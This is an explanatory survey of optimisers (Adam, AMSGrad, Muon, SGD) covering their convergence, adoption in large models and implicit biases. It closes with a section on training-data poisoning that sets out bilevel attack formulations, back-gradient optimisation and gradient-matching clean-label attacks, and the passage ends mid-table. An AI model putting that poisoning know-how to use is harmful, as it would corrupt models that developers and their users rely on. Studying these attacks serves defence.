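Developers use β₂ values far above 0.1. At β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.999, Adam still fails on the three-step example, but only if C exceeds 2 by less than about 0.00005. It also fails at these settings when the large slope is rarer and larger. If the slope is 1,000 once every 1,000 steps and −1 otherwise, the slopes add up to +1 per cycle, so SGD moves by −η. Adam moves by about +7η, in the wrong direction. A rare gradient loses influence under Adam if its parameter also receives frequent small gradients of the opposite sign.

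Reddi and colleagues proved that such a problem exists for any fixed β₁ and β₂ with β₁ < √β₂, which includes the usual settings. Heilman and Mohanty removed that condition, using slopes between 1 and 3 in size, and extended the result to AdamW and several other optimisers. In these proofs, the problem depends on β₁ and β₂. Heilman and Mohanty also cite work in which Adam converges on a given problem when β₁ and β₂ are chosen to suit it.

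Tran and Le (2019), in *On the Convergence Proof of AMSGrad and a New Version*, found a gap in AMSGrad's convergence proof and supplied a new proof. *SGD with a Constant Large Learning Rate Can Converge to Local Maxima* (2021) gives a simple non-convex problem on which AMSGrad ends at a local maximum. According to Heilman and Mohanty, Adam is still more widely used than AMSGrad, despite having weaker guarantees.

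### Muon treats a weight matrix as a whole

Most of a large network's parameters are entries in matrices, each of which turns one layer's output into the next layer's input. Adam scales the step for each entry separately, regardless of its place in the matrix. Muon, which Keller Jordan and six colleagues introduced in 2024, updates each matrix as a unit.

Any matrix is a sum of simple patterns, each of which links one input direction to one output direction. The strength of a pattern is called its singular value. Muon accumulates the gradients of a weight matrix W into a momentum matrix M, then keeps the patterns of M but sets all their strengths to about 1:

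M(t) = μM(t−1) + G(t)

W(t) = W(t−1) − η · orth(M(t))

Here G is the gradient matrix and μ is the momentum coefficient. In *Towards Understanding the Power and Limits of the Muon Optimizer*, Shen, Shi and colleagues (2026) define orth as finding the closest matrix whose rows or columns are perpendicular and have length 1. For a square matrix, this is the closest orthogonal matrix.

For example, let M have the rows (5.05, 4.95) and (4.95, 5.05). M is the sum of two patterns. The first has strength 10 and changes all four entries in the same direction. The second has strength 0.1 and raises the diagonal entries while lowering the other two.

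| Optimiser | Rows of the update, before multiplying by −η | Strong pattern | Weak pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | (5.05, 4.95), (4.95, 5.05) | 10 | 0.1 |
| Adam, with steady gradients | (1, 1), (1, 1) | 2 | 0 |
| Muon, exact | (1, 0), (0, 1) | 1 | 1 |

Adam equalises the four entries and in doing so removes the weak pattern altogether. Muon gives both patterns the same strength.

Computing the singular values exactly would be slow, so Muon approximates the result with a method called Newton–Schulz iteration. It divides M by the square root of the sum of its squared entries to obtain a matrix X. It then repeats this replacement five times:

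X → 3.4445X − 4.7750(XXᵀ)X + 2.0315(XXᵀ)²X

Each round changes a singular value s to 3.4445s − 4.7750s³ + 2.0315s⁵ and leaves the patterns themselves alone. In the example, the two strengths change as follows:

| Round | Strong pattern | Weak pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 1.000 | 0.010 |
| 1 | 0.701 | 0.034 |
| 2 | 1.114 | 0.118 |
| 3 | 0.721 | 0.400 |
| 4 | 1.090 | 1.093 |
| 5 | 0.696 | 0.699 |

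The result is not exactly orthogonal, since both strengths end near 0.7 instead of 1, but the ratio of 100 to 1 has gone.

Muon applies only to matrices inside the network. In *Muon optimizer*, Jordan recommends AdamW for the output layer, all single numbers and vectors, and the embedding table, which holds a row of numbers for each word or word fragment. A row of this table often receives a gradient only when its word or fragment occurs in the batch, so the calculation for rare gradients still applies to parts of a model trained with Muon.

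The size of a Muon update does not depend on the size of the gradient. Shen and colleagues argue that this is why Muon makes fast progress early in training and slower progress later. Its steps stay large far from a minimum, even where the gradient is small, but they overshoot near a minimum unless the learning rate falls. When they trained a small language model at a constant learning rate, Muon's loss fell quickly for 500 steps and then levelled off at a relatively high value. Lowering the rate during training reduced the problem but also slowed early progress. Their experiments suggest starting with Muon and switching to AdamW for the last part of training.

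### Which optimisers large models use

AdamW was the standard optimiser for large language models for years, and some developers still used it in 2025. Zhao, Wertheimer and colleagues (2026), in *The Ephemeral Cost of Switching Optimizers Across LLM Training Stages*, say that Alibaba trained its Qwen3 models, released in 2025, with AdamW. According to the model reports that Heilman and Mohanty quote, Meta also used AdamW for Llama 2, and DeepSeek used it for DeepSeek-V3, which it released at the end of 2024.

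Several developers have since moved to Muon. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the developer's own report, describes two models trained on 32 trillion and 33 trillion tokens (words or fragments of words). Muon updated most of their parameters, and AdamW updated the embedding table, the output layer and the weights that rescale signals between layers. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), the report on the successor, describes changing the first layer of the image encoder to make it compatible with Muon. *Motif 3* (2026) names Muon as the primary optimiser throughout training. Shen and colleagues list three more models whose technical reports describe using Muon: Kimi K2 (2025), GLM-5 (2026) and Qwen3.8-Flash (2026).

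By 2026, some of the largest models with published training details had been trained with Muon, usually together with AdamW. These reports do not cover models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, so they cannot show which optimiser is most common overall.

Developers adopted Muon mainly to save computation. *When Does Muon Help Agentic Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) cites a finding that, in models with billions of parameters, Muon reached AdamW's final loss with about 52% of the computation. Muon also uses less memory, because it stores one running average per parameter where Adam stores two. PyTorch's version makes switching easier with an option that multiplies the update by 0.2 times the square root of the matrix's longer side. The typical change to an entry is then about 0.2η, close to AdamW's on noisy gradients, so developers can reuse the learning rate and weight decay they tuned for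 AdamW.

Muon also causes new problems. *Motif 3* reports that some of the model's attention scores, which determine how strongly each word draws on others, grew too large under Muon. The developers added a rule that rescales the weights responsible whenever a score passes a threshold.

A model's optimiser can change between the main training run and later fine-tuning. Zhao and colleagues trained models with 1.2 billion parameters using different mixtures of AdamW and Muon steps in each stage. They found little evidence that switching lowered final performance, but models forgot less of their original training data when the optimiser stayed the same. They also fine-tuned six published models with up to 14 billion parameters, all trained with AdamW. Muon gave a higher average score than AdamW on five of them, but for the Qwen models the differences were small compared with the variation between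 runs.

### Equal data and equal time

A Muon step takes longer than an AdamW step, so learning more per training example may not mean learning more per hour. In *When Does Muon Actually Win?*, Akhtar, Nounou and colleagues (2026) compared the two optimisers on a single graphics processor. They trained two language models, with 17.7 million and 33.6 million parameters, and an image classifier with 2.7 million. They trained the classifier on two versions of a 100-class data set, one balanced and the other with up to 100 times more examples of some classes than of others. For each task and optimiser, they tried 23 settings, then trained with the best one five times, using the same starting parameters and data order for both optimisers.

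The table shows how much lower Muon's validation loss was on average over the run. A minus sign means that AdamW's was lower.

| Task | Equal data | Equal time | Share of training time spent on the optimiser: Muon, AdamW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language, 17.7 million parameters | 3.3% | −7.0% | 63%, 9% |
| Language, 33.6 million parameters | 4.5% | −3.4% | 56%, 9% |
| Images, balanced | 17.0% | 19.7% | 70%, 7% |
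| Images, unbalanced | 22.4% | 22.3% | 63%, 6% |

With equal data, Muon also had the lower test loss in all 20 pairs of runs, but it processed data at only 34% to 47% of AdamW's speed. Its lead on images was large enough to make up for this. On language, AdamW did better within the time budget, though for the larger model the final difference was only 0.7%, within the margin of error.

Muon was also more sensitive to tuning than AdamW. With one setting picked at random from the 23, its loss averaged about 14% worse than with the best setting, compared with 8% for AdamW. With the best of ten random settings, both gaps fell below 1%.

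The result on running time does not carry over to large models, because Muon orthogonalises each matrix once per update, however many tokens the batch contains. For a square matrix of width d, five Newton–Schulz rounds take about 30d³ operations, while the forward and backward passes take about 6d² per token. With B tokens in the batch, Muon therefore adds about 5d/B to the arithmetic of those passes. Akhtar and colleagues used 4,096 tokens per update, which means about 47% more arithmetic for a matrix of width 384. This accounts for only part of the slowdown they measured, and they could not tell how much came from inefficient use of the processor. *DeepSeek-V4* reports batches of up to 75.5 million tokens for the smaller of its two models. At that batch size, even a matrix of width 8,192 would need only about 0.05% more arithmetic.

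Large runs also take extra time because they spread each matrix over many processors, which must exchange data before they can orthogonalise it. Jordan puts Muon's total overhead below 3% of running time. *Gram Newton-Schulz* describes a reworked calculation that reduces this overhead, cutting the optimiser's running time by up to half in models with a trillion parameters.

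## When Adam beats SGD and how their solutions differ

SGD needs less memory than Adam, but developers rarely train language models with it because it usually ends with a higher loss. On many image models, SGD does as well as Adam or better. This divide roughly follows network type. Most language models are transformers, in which attention layers let each position in a text draw on the others. For a long time, most image models were convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across the whole picture. Researchers have attributed Adam's advantage to gradient noise, the many rare words in text, uneven curvature in transformers and large batches.

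### Heavy-tailed gradient noise

In *Why are Adaptive Methods Good for Attention Models?*, Zhang, Karimireddy and colleagues (2019) argued that SGD does poorly on transformers partly because the gradient noise is heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme values occur much more often than a bell curve would predict. SGD needs a learning rate low enough to keep training stable on the worst batches, whereas Adam and gradient clipping both limit the steps that outlier gradients cause. Their method, which clips each parameter's gradient separately, gave better results on BERT, an early language transformer.

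*Noise Is Not the Main Factor Behind the Gap* (2023) tested whether noise is the main cause of the gap between Adam and SGD by training transformers on full batches, which have no sampling noise. The gap stayed as large or grew, because Adam gained more than SGD from the reduction in noise. Sign descent, which moves every parameter by η against the sign of its gradient, did poorly with small batches but came close to Adam in full-batch training. This suggests that Adam's advantage comes mainly from giving parameters similar step sizes, but it does not explain why similar step sizes help.

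### Rare words

One proposed reason is that most words are rare. A language model predicts the next token, so every token in its vocabulary is a class, or possible answer. Word frequencies roughly follow Zipf's law, under which the kth most common word is 1/k as frequent as the most common one. In a vocabulary of 50,000 such words, those outside the top 100 together make up about 54% of the text, although none accounts for more than 0.09%.

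*Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models* (Kunstner, Yadav and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the problem with a model in which each class has its own parameter w and a loss of ½w², weighted by the class's frequency π. The gradient is πw, so gradient descent multiplies w by 1 − ηπ at each step, where η is the learning rate. Suppose a common word makes up 10% of the text and a rare one 0.01%. A learning rate of 10 brings the common word's parameter to zero in one step but shrinks the rare word's by only 0.1% per step, so the rare word's parameter takes 693 steps to halve. Any rate above 20 makes the common word's parameter diverge. Sign descent moves both parameters by the same amount at each step, so with steps of 0.01, both get from 1 to 0 in 100 steps.

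When Kunstner and colleagues trained a small GPT-2 language model, SGD made little or no progress on the rarest words, while Adam made progress at every frequency. To check that frequency was the cause, they altered MNIST, a handwritten-digit dataset with ten classes of about 5,000 images each. They added about 10,000 new classes of five images each by copying digits and drawing a barcode in the corner of each copy. On the original digits, both optimisers drove the loss of a convolutional network to zero. On the altered set, gradient descent barely improved on the rare classes, which made up half of the images, while Adam learned both the rare and the common classes.

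Giving rare classes more weight in the loss also improved SGD's results, as the explanation predicts. But imbalance alone does not always slow gradient descent. If the inputs are nearly perpendicular to one another, gradient descent fits the rare classes quickly too.

### Curvature that differs between layers

Separate step sizes may also help because curvature differs from one part of a transformer to another. Suppose the curvatures in one layer range from 100 to 200 and those in another from 1 to 2. SGD has a single learning rate, so its speed depends on the ratio of the largest curvature to the smallest across the whole network, which is 200. With a separate rate for each layer, the ratio that matters is only 2. *On the Principles Behind Neural Network Optimizers* (2026) proves for quadratic losses that the number of steps Adam needs depends on the largest ratio within any one block of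 parameters, while the number gradient descent needs depends on the ratio for the whole model.

*Why Transformers Need Adam* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) measured these curvatures in real networks. The distribution across the whole network was similar for convolutional networks and transformers, but it differed between blocks only in transformers, for example between the embedding table and the separate attention matrices. The table shows a score for how much the distributions differed between blocks at the start of training.

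| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| Two convolutional networks | 0.09 and 0.10 |
| GPT-2, after earlier training | 18.84 |
| MLP-Mixer, an image model without attention | 34.90 |
| BERT | 53.38 |
| GPT-2, from scratch | 83.23 |
| ViT-base, a vision transformer | 286.41 |

SGD fell further behind Adam as the score rose. SGD also lagged on MLP-Mixer, so the problem is not specific to attention. In a separate experiment, Zhang, Chen and colleagues rescaled the layers of a four-layer network to make them more uneven, and SGD's accuracy gradually dropped below Adam's.

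The two explanations conflict over vision transformers. Zhang, Chen and colleagues found that SGD did much worse than Adam on ordinary ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Kunstner and colleagues found that the two did about equally well on ordinary ImageNet, and saw a gap only after making some classes rare.

### Small batches

Neither explanation covers batch size, which turned out to matter a great deal. In *Is your batch size the problem?*, Srećković, Geiping and Orvieto (2025) trained a language model with 160 million parameters on 1.3 billion tokens, using batches of 64, 256 and 1,024 sequences. After tuning the learning rate and momentum for both optimisers, they found that SGD with momentum matched Adam at the smallest batch size and fell behind as batches grew. Smaller batches have noisier gradients, so more noise went with a smaller gap, the opposite of what the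 heavy-tail explanation predicts.

With a fixed amount of data, batches of 1,024 allow only one sixteenth as many updates as batches of 64. When Srećković and colleagues allowed more updates, SGD began to catch up with Adam at larger batch sizes too. They also trained models with 410 million and 1 billion parameters, using batches of 8 and 16 sequences, and SGD beat Adam on both. The larger run took 850,000 updates.

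Adam gains more than SGD from large batches because averaging makes the sign of the gradient more reliable. Suppose a parameter's true slope is 1, and each example adds normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 10. A single example gives the right sign about 54% of the time, so sign descent advances by only 0.08η per step on average. A batch of 100 gives the right sign 84% of the time, raising the average advance to 0.68η. SGD's average step is η in both cases. SGD could use the cleaner gradient to take larger steps, but the steepest direction limits its learning rate.

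In *Small Batch Size Training for Language Models*, Marek, Lotfi and colleagues (2025) tested batch sizes from one to 4,096 sequences. On a 30-million-parameter model, SGD, Adam, Muon and Adafactor (a memory-saving variant of Adam) all did best with the smallest batches, where they reached similar losses. On a 1.3-billion-parameter model, SGD without momentum and with a batch size of one matched AdamW with a batch size of 512. That comparison favoured SGD, because SGD had the best of four learning rates, while AdamW used GPT-3's published settings without further tuning. On a 124-million-parameter model, where both had tuned learning rates, SGD did slightly worse than AdamW.

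Adam needs a higher β₂ at small batch sizes. At β₂ = 0.95, a gradient's weight in v halves after about 13.5 updates. Those updates cover about 6,900 sequences at a batch size of 512 but fewer than 14 at a batch size of one, too few for a stable average. Marek and colleagues recommend keeping this half-life constant in tokens, which means raising β₂ to about 0.9999 for a batch size of one. With this change, Adam beat the AdamW baseline on the largest model. Srećković and colleagues kept β₂ at 0.95 throughout, which may have hurt Adam in the runs that SGD won.

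### One comparison across four types of data

*Beyond a Single Explanation of the Adam-SGD Gap* (Zhang, Islamov and colleagues, 2026) tests all these explanations under the same training procedure, using a transformer and another kind of network trained on each of four types of data.

| Data | What the model predicts | Class frequencies | Networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb, text from the web | Next of 50,257 tokens | Zipf's law | GPT, gated convolutional network |
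| ImageNet-21K, photographs | One of 19,167 labels | Zipf's law | Vision transformer, ResNet-50 |
| HG38, the human genome | Next of five letters | Nearly equal | GPT, GatedDeltaNet |
| ZINC250K, molecules | A number related to solubility | No classes | GRIT, graph attention network |

They usually tried four momentum values between 0.9 and 0.999 with four to six learning rates for each network and batch size, then compared the best SGD run with the best Adam run. Tuning GPT on web text took 200 runs. Both optimisers used clipping, and neither used weight decay in the main experiments. Adam usually had β₁ = β₂, so that each optimiser had two settings to tune. They mainly measured training loss, but results on new text and images followed the same pattern.

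Adam does not need rare classes to beat SGD. In the genome data, the four DNA letters occur about equally often, and a fifth symbol, N, marks the few positions that nobody has sequenced. At a batch size of 256, SGD's final loss was still about 11% higher than Adam's. The gap persisted when the researchers grouped the letters in fours or sixes, which produced larger vocabularies with rare tokens. On the molecule data, which has no classes, SGD's error was about 20% higher than Adam's at a batch size of 1,024.

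Rare classes are not enough to give Adam an advantage either. ImageNet-21K has thousands of them, yet on a vision transformer with 18 million parameters and a batch size of 256, SGD's final loss was about 12% lower than Adam's. This also counts against uneven curvature as a complete explanation, because a vision transformer combines several very different kinds of layer. Zhang, Islamov and colleagues also repeated an experiment by Kunstner and colleagues on images with rare classes. They found a gap of 0.183 in Adam's favour, which fell to 0.012 with a more modern vision transformer and clipping.

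Whether Adam or SGD performs better can depend on the network's design, even when the data is the same. One experiment started with ResNet-50, a convolutional network, and added three features of the newer ConvNeXt design one after another. The table gives the results on ImageNet-21K at a batch size of 1,024.

| Network | Adam's loss | SGD's loss | Lower loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 6.133 | 5.337 | SGD, by 13.0% |
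| + a different way of rescaling signals (LayerNorm) | 7.725 | 7.162 | SGD, by 7.3% |
| + a smoother activation function (GeLU) | 6.275 | 6.306 | Adam, by 0.5% |
| + filters that treat each channel separately | 6.071 | 6.791 | Adam, by 11.9% |
| ConvNeXt | 5.955 | 6.880 | Adam, by 15.5% |

None of the three changes put Adam ahead on its own. In the language model, the gap was 10% after convolutions replaced attention, compared with 8% before. Using Adam only for the output layer and SGD for everything else closed 69% of the gap, while using Adam only for the embedding table closed 33%. Both layers work directly with individual tokens, so rare words may still matter in language models even though they do not explain the gap elsewhere.

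### The crossover batch size

As batches grew, the advantage shifted from SGD towards Adam in all the settings that Zhang, Islamov and colleagues compared. The batch size at which the two perform equally well, which they call the crossover batch size, varied between settings. It was largest for ImageNet-21K, with either type of network, which fits SGD's long record of success on images. Some settings had no crossover within the range tested. GPT trained on the genome did better with Adam even at a batch size of one, and ResNet-50 did better with SGD even at 65,536.

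SGD's advantage at small batch sizes depends partly on the restriction β₁ = β₂. When the two were tuned separately for GPT on web text, Adam roughly matched SGD at batch sizes of 1 and 16, but it needed β₂ values of about 0.9999 and 0.999 respectively. With β₂ this close to 1, v hardly changes from step to step, so Adam loses most of its adaptivity and behaves much like SGD.

The paper also explains the crossover theoretically by comparing convergence guarantees for sign descent and for SGD with steps of fixed length. On a quadratic loss with d parameters, the result depends on r, the sum of the curvatures divided by the largest. If r exceeds the cube root of d, SGD has the better guarantee at every batch size. If r is smaller, sign descent has the better guarantee either at every batch size or above some crossover. For 1,000 parameters, the threshold is 10. Curvatures that fall off as 1,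 ½, ⅓ and so on give r ≈ 7.5, so a crossover is possible, while 1,000 equal curvatures give r = 1,000, so SGD has the better guarantee. The theory can account for all three observed patterns, but it compares upper bounds rather than actual losses and does not predict the crossover batch size of a real network.

Longer training narrows the gap between Adam and SGD. On ImageNet-21K, it shrank towards zero over 16 epochs, regardless of which optimiser had been ahead. A GPT model trained for 80 epochs on 10 million tokens reached a loss near zero with both. SGD stayed behind Adam when training made only one pass over a billion tokens, as is typical for large language models.

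### Two solutions to the same data

Two optimisers that both fit the training data perfectly can produce different models. A linear classifier with two weights shows why. It gives an input the score w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and predicts the label +1 if the score is positive and −1 if it is negative. If the training data are the points (2, 1) with label +1 and (−2, −1) with label −1, any weights for which 2w₁ + w₂ is positive classify both correctly.

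Let s be an example's score multiplied by its label. The usual loss for this task is the logistic loss, log(1 + e⁻ˢ). It falls as s grows but never reaches zero, so training keeps enlarging the weights and only their direction converges.

A classifier's margin is the smallest s in the training data divided by the size of the weight vector. Without this division, doubling the weights would double the margin even though no prediction would change. Under the Euclidean norm, the size is √(w₁² + w₂²), and the margin is the distance from the dividing line to the nearest training point. Under the maximum norm, the size is the larger of |w₁| and |w₂|.

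In the example, every gradient is a negative multiple of (2, 1), so gradient descent from zero weights moves along (2, 1). Adam with ε = 0 changes both weights by the same amount, so it moves along (1, 1).

| Optimiser | Direction of the weights | Euclidean margin | Maximum-norm margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | (2, 1) | 2.24 | 2.5 |
| Adam, ε = 0 | (1, 1) | 2.12 | 3 |

Each optimiser reaches the largest possible margin under its own norm. The resulting models agree on the training data but disagree on some new inputs. For the point (1, −1.5), the weights (2, 1) give a score of 0.5 and the weights (1, 1) give −0.5, so the predicted labels differ.

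With more training points, those with the smallest s determine the final direction, because an example's influence on the gradient is roughly proportional to e⁻ˢ once s is large. A point with s = 5 has about 150 times the influence of one with s = 10, and doubling the weights raises the ratio to about 22,000. Late in training, both optimisers therefore respond almost entirely to the points nearest the dividing line.

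Researchers call this preference for one solution among many an implicit bias, and have proved it for linear classifiers under certain conditions. *On the Two Faces of Adam in Separable Linear Classification* (Fan and Szepesvári, 2026) assumes that some set of weights classifies every training example correctly, that the loss is logistic and that Adam uses full batches. It also assumes β₁ ≤ β₂ and learning rates that decrease as 1/tᵃ, where t is the step number and ⅓ < a ≤ 1. Under these assumptions, Adam approaches the largest maximum-norm margin if ε = 0. If ε is positive, it eventually approaches the largest Euclidean margin, as gradient descent does, because the gradients shrink as the loss falls. Once they are much smaller than ε, Adam divides every gradient by almost the same number.

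When ε is small, Adam's updates change long before its solution does. Fan and Szepesvári show that, with learning rates that decrease as 1/√t, the updates start to resemble gradient descent after a number of steps proportional to (log 1/ε)², while the weights are still close to the maximum-norm solution. Reaching a chosen Euclidean margin above that of every maximum-norm solution takes a number of steps that grows as a power of 1/ε. Lowering ε from 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻¹⁶ would multiply the first number of steps by only four, but the second by a power of 10⁸. In practice, training would often end before reaching that margin.

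Small batches can remove the difference. SGD favours the Euclidean margin at any batch size, according to earlier work described in *Implicit Bias of Per-sample Adam on Separable Data* (2025). The paper proves that Adam with a batch size of one can reach the Euclidean solution on data where full-batch Adam reaches the maximum-norm one. In these data, all of an example's features have the same magnitude and differ only in sign. The gradient from a single example is therefore equally large for every parameter. This makes v the same for every parameter, so Adam no longer rescales one parameter relative to another. On other data, Adam's solution with a batch size of one depends on the examples.

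These theorems cover linear models, but experiments have found related differences in neural networks. *Understanding the robustness difference between stochastic gradient descent and adaptive gradient methods* (Ma, Pan and Farahmand, 2023) compared networks trained with SGD, Adam and RMSProp on seven image data sets. Their accuracy on ordinary test images was similar, but the SGD models were consistently more accurate when the images had random noise or small changes chosen to cause errors.

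Ma and colleagues attribute this to smaller weights. A change of length p in the input can alter a linear model's score by at most p times the Euclidean size of the weights. In the two-point example, the weights (2, 1) have a size of 2.24 and give the first point a score of 5, while equal weights that give the same score have a size of 2.36. The researchers' bound on how strongly a network's output can react to its input was also smaller for SGD. They altered images shown to trained models, so their tests do not measure resistance to poisoned training data.

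### Rare facts and corrupted text

Muon learns common and rare examples more evenly than Adam does. In *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a language model with 160 million parameters on invented biographies of more than 200,000 people. A few people appeared very often and most appeared rarely. The model then answered questions about details such as birthdays and employers. It became nearly perfect on the people who appeared most often, whether it was trained with SGD, Adam or Muon. On rare people, SGD did worst and Muon did best, and Muon's results varied less between runs than Adam's.

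The proposed explanation is that some weight matrices act as memories. In the simplest case, each fact adds one pattern to a matrix, linking an input direction that represents, for example, a person's name to an output direction that represents their birthday. Common facts produce stronger patterns in the gradient than rare ones. Muon evens out these strengths, so the model can learn rare facts as quickly as common ones.

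In a separate test on web text, Wang, Zhang and colleagues used Muon for some matrices and Adam for the rest. Using Muon only for the matrices that earlier research had linked to stored facts achieved about 94% of the loss reduction from using it throughout, compared with about 9% when they used it only for the matrices that determine where attention goes.

They also proved a result for a one-layer memory with K facts, some common and the rest rare. It assumes that the directions for different facts are perpendicular and leaves out momentum. When a model trained with Muon has learned its best-known fact almost perfectly, it has learned every other fact almost as well. At the same stage with gradient descent, if 20% of the facts make up 80% of the data, the probability that the model assigns to the right answer for its worst-known fact falls almost as fast as 1/K as K grows. The result for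 sign descent, which stands in for Adam, depends on how the model represents the facts. In some cases the model learns them as evenly as with Muon, while in others the probability for its worst-known fact falls as K⁻⁰·³.

An optimiser that learns rare facts well may also memorise errors well. Liu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Optimizer-Model Consistency*, mixed ordinary text with sequences of randomly shuffled tokens. A model can learn these sequences only by rote, because the token order follows no pattern. After training, they gave the model 128 tokens from a training sequence and checked whether it continued the sequence exactly.

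| Optimiser | Ordinary text, next token | Shuffled text, next token | Ordinary text, next 8 tokens | Shuffled text, next 8 tokens | Training loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muon | 88.9% | 65.0% | 44.8% | 12.2% | 1.143 |
| AdamW | 90.1% | 55.8% | 49.8% | 7.0% | 1.440 |
| SGD | 93.4% | 32.9% | 60.3% | 1.3% | 2.310 |

Muon memorised more of the shuffled text than the other optimisers and started much earlier. It also reached the lowest training loss, but it reproduced slightly less of the ordinary text than AdamW and much less than SGD.

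Liu and colleagues designed this test to explain an earlier result from fine-tuning. They had trained GPT-2 models with Muon or AdamW, then fine-tuned each with the same optimiser. The Muon model started with a lower loss on every task. After fine-tuning, it balanced learning the new task and remembering the old data clearly better than the AdamW model on instruction-following, slightly better on code and slightly worse on mathematics. They suggest that Muon memorises small data sets before the model has learned their patterns. The shuffled-text test supports this explanation but did not involve fine-tuning, so it is only indirect evidence of how Muon treats corrupted examples during fine-tuning.

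## Training examples crafted to steer the gradient

Suppose a model consists of a single number, θ, and its training data are 100 numbers that it should match as closely as possible. Ninety-nine of them are 0, and an attacker has set the last one to 100. With half the squared error as the loss, an example of value y has a slope of θ − y. The average slope is

(99θ + (θ − 100))/100 = θ − 1

so gradient descent settles at θ = 1. Starting from 0 with a learning rate of 0.1, it goes to 0.1, 0.19 and then 0.271. At θ = 1, each of the 99 genuine examples has a slope of 1 and the poisoned one has a slope of −99, and these cancel.

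A poisoned value of p moves the minimum to p/100. An attacker who wants θ to end at 5 can therefore set the last example to 500. If the developer rejects values above 10 as implausible, the attacker can move θ only to 0.1. Neural networks have no such simple formula linking the data to the result of training, so an attacker has to estimate how poisoned examples will change the result.

### Poisoning as a two-level problem

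Researchers describe the attacker's task as two nested optimisation problems. The developer trains on clean data C and poisoned data P, and the attacker chooses P in advance:

choose P to minimise A(θ*(P)), where θ*(P) minimises L(θ) on C and P together

A is the attacker's loss, which is low when the trained model does what the attacker wants. In an availability attack, A can be the negative of the model's loss on genuine examples. In a targeted attack, it can be the model's loss on one chosen input, computed with the attacker's chosen label.

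The attacker can tackle the outer problem by gradient descent on the data. If the goal in the one-number model is θ = 5, the attacker's loss can be ½(θ − 5)². At p = 100, training gives θ = 1, where this loss has a slope of −4. Raising p by 1 raises the trained θ by 0.01, so the slope with respect to p is −4 × 0.01 = −0.04, and raising p lowers the attacker's loss. In a larger model, the difficult part is computing the equivalent of the 0.01, which is how much the trained parameters change when the data changes.

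For convex losses, an attacker can calculate this response directly. The training gradient is zero at the minimum and must stay zero as the poison changes, which determines how far the minimum moves. However, *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization* (Muñoz-González, Paudice and colleagues, 2017) explains that the calculation uses a matrix with one curvature value for every pair of parameters. With d parameters, the calculation needs memory proportional to d² and time proportional to d³. One network in the paper's experiments had over 450,000 parameters, so its matrix would have had about 200 billion entries. Some methods avoid storing the matrix, but they still require training to end almost exactly at a minimum, which neural network training seldom does.

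### Differentiating through a training run

The alternative is to treat training as one long calculation and apply the chain rule to all of it. In the one-number model, each update at a learning rate of 0.1 is

θ(t+1) = 0.9θ(t) + 0.001p

Raising p by 1 therefore raises θ by 0.001 after one update, 0.0065 after ten and 0.00998 after 60, close to the final increase of 0.01. The attacker can tell which way to change p from even a short run.

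An image has thousands of pixel values, and tracing each one's effect forwards through training would be slow. Backpropagation finds all the effects at once by working backwards from the end of training, but it needs the parameters from every update. Storing these takes about 40 gigabytes for a network with a million parameters and 10,000 updates. Direct differentiation also stores every intermediate result within each update. According to *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2025), this would take terabytes even for a toy model trained on handwritten digits.

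Back-gradient optimisation stores only the final parameters of a training run and recovers the earlier ones by undoing the updates one at a time. Other researchers had developed this technique for tuning training settings. Muñoz-González and colleagues used it for poisoning, with shortened training runs of 60 to 200 updates for most of their attacks.

Undoing an update exactly requires the gradient at the earlier parameters, which are not yet known. The 2017 algorithm used the gradient at the later parameters instead. In the one-number model, undoing the first update this way takes the parameter from 0.1 back to 0.01 instead of 0. Momentum solves this problem in principle, because the velocity gives the distance the last update moved the parameters. But recovering the previous velocity means dividing by the momentum coefficient. At a coefficient of 0.9, each division magnifies rounding errors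 by about 11%, so they grow by a factor of about 38,000 over 100 steps.

The attack worked much better on small models than on a deep network. Muñoz-González and colleagues trained spam filters on 100 emails and added poisoned ones until these made up about 15% of the data. Error rates rose to as much as 30% for two linear models and 25% for a small neural network. On handwritten digits, a poisoned share below 6% almost doubled a linear classifier's error rate. Back-gradient optimisation also made it feasible to compute an attack on a convolutional network with 450,000 parameters, but ten poisoned images, under 1% of its training data, had no significant effect. The same number raised a linear classifier's error rate from 2% to 4.3%.

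Engstrom and colleagues later found a way to compute exact gradients through long training runs. Their algorithm, REPLAY, saves the parameters at a few points and reruns the updates between those points as needed. If it splits training into tenths, and each tenth into tenths again, a run of 1,000 updates needs about 30 saved states and about as much computation as four training runs. Each rerun must use the same data order and random numbers. The gradients were often infinite for ordinary training procedures, so the researchers also redesigned training to respond more smoothly to changes in the data. Their availability attack cut an image classifier's accuracy on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes, from 92% to 78%. The best earlier attack had reduced it only to 91%.

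### Matching gradients instead

*Witches' Brew* (Geiping, Fowl and colleagues, 2020) avoided differentiating through training altogether. MetaPoison, a method from earlier that year, had differentiated through only two updates at a time, but repeated this for 24 models at different stages of training. Geiping and colleagues calculated that one MetaPoison attack took as much computation as about 8,900 epochs of normal training.

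The attack aims to make a model mislabel one particular image, the target. If the attacker could add the target to the training data with the wrong label, its gradient would move the model's weights directly towards that mistake. A clean-label attacker cannot do this, but can slightly alter correctly labelled images so that their gradient points in nearly the same direction as the mislabelled target's.

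The cosine measures how well two gradients align. It is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths, so it is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite.

A linear classifier with two weights shows the effect. It predicts a label from the sign of its score, θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂. With half the squared error as the loss, an example with input x and label y has the gradient (score − y)x. At θ = 0, every score is zero, so the gradient is −yx.

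The target is the point (1, 0), which has true label −1 but which the attacker wants the model to label +1. With the attacker's label, the target's gradient at θ = 0 would be (−1, 0). The training data contain one genuine example, (0.7, −0.7) with label −1, and one example that the attacker can alter, (0.6, 0.8) with label +1. The attacker moves the second example to (0.8, 0.6) without changing its label.

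| | Before the change | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker's example | (0.6, 0.8) | (0.8, 0.6) |
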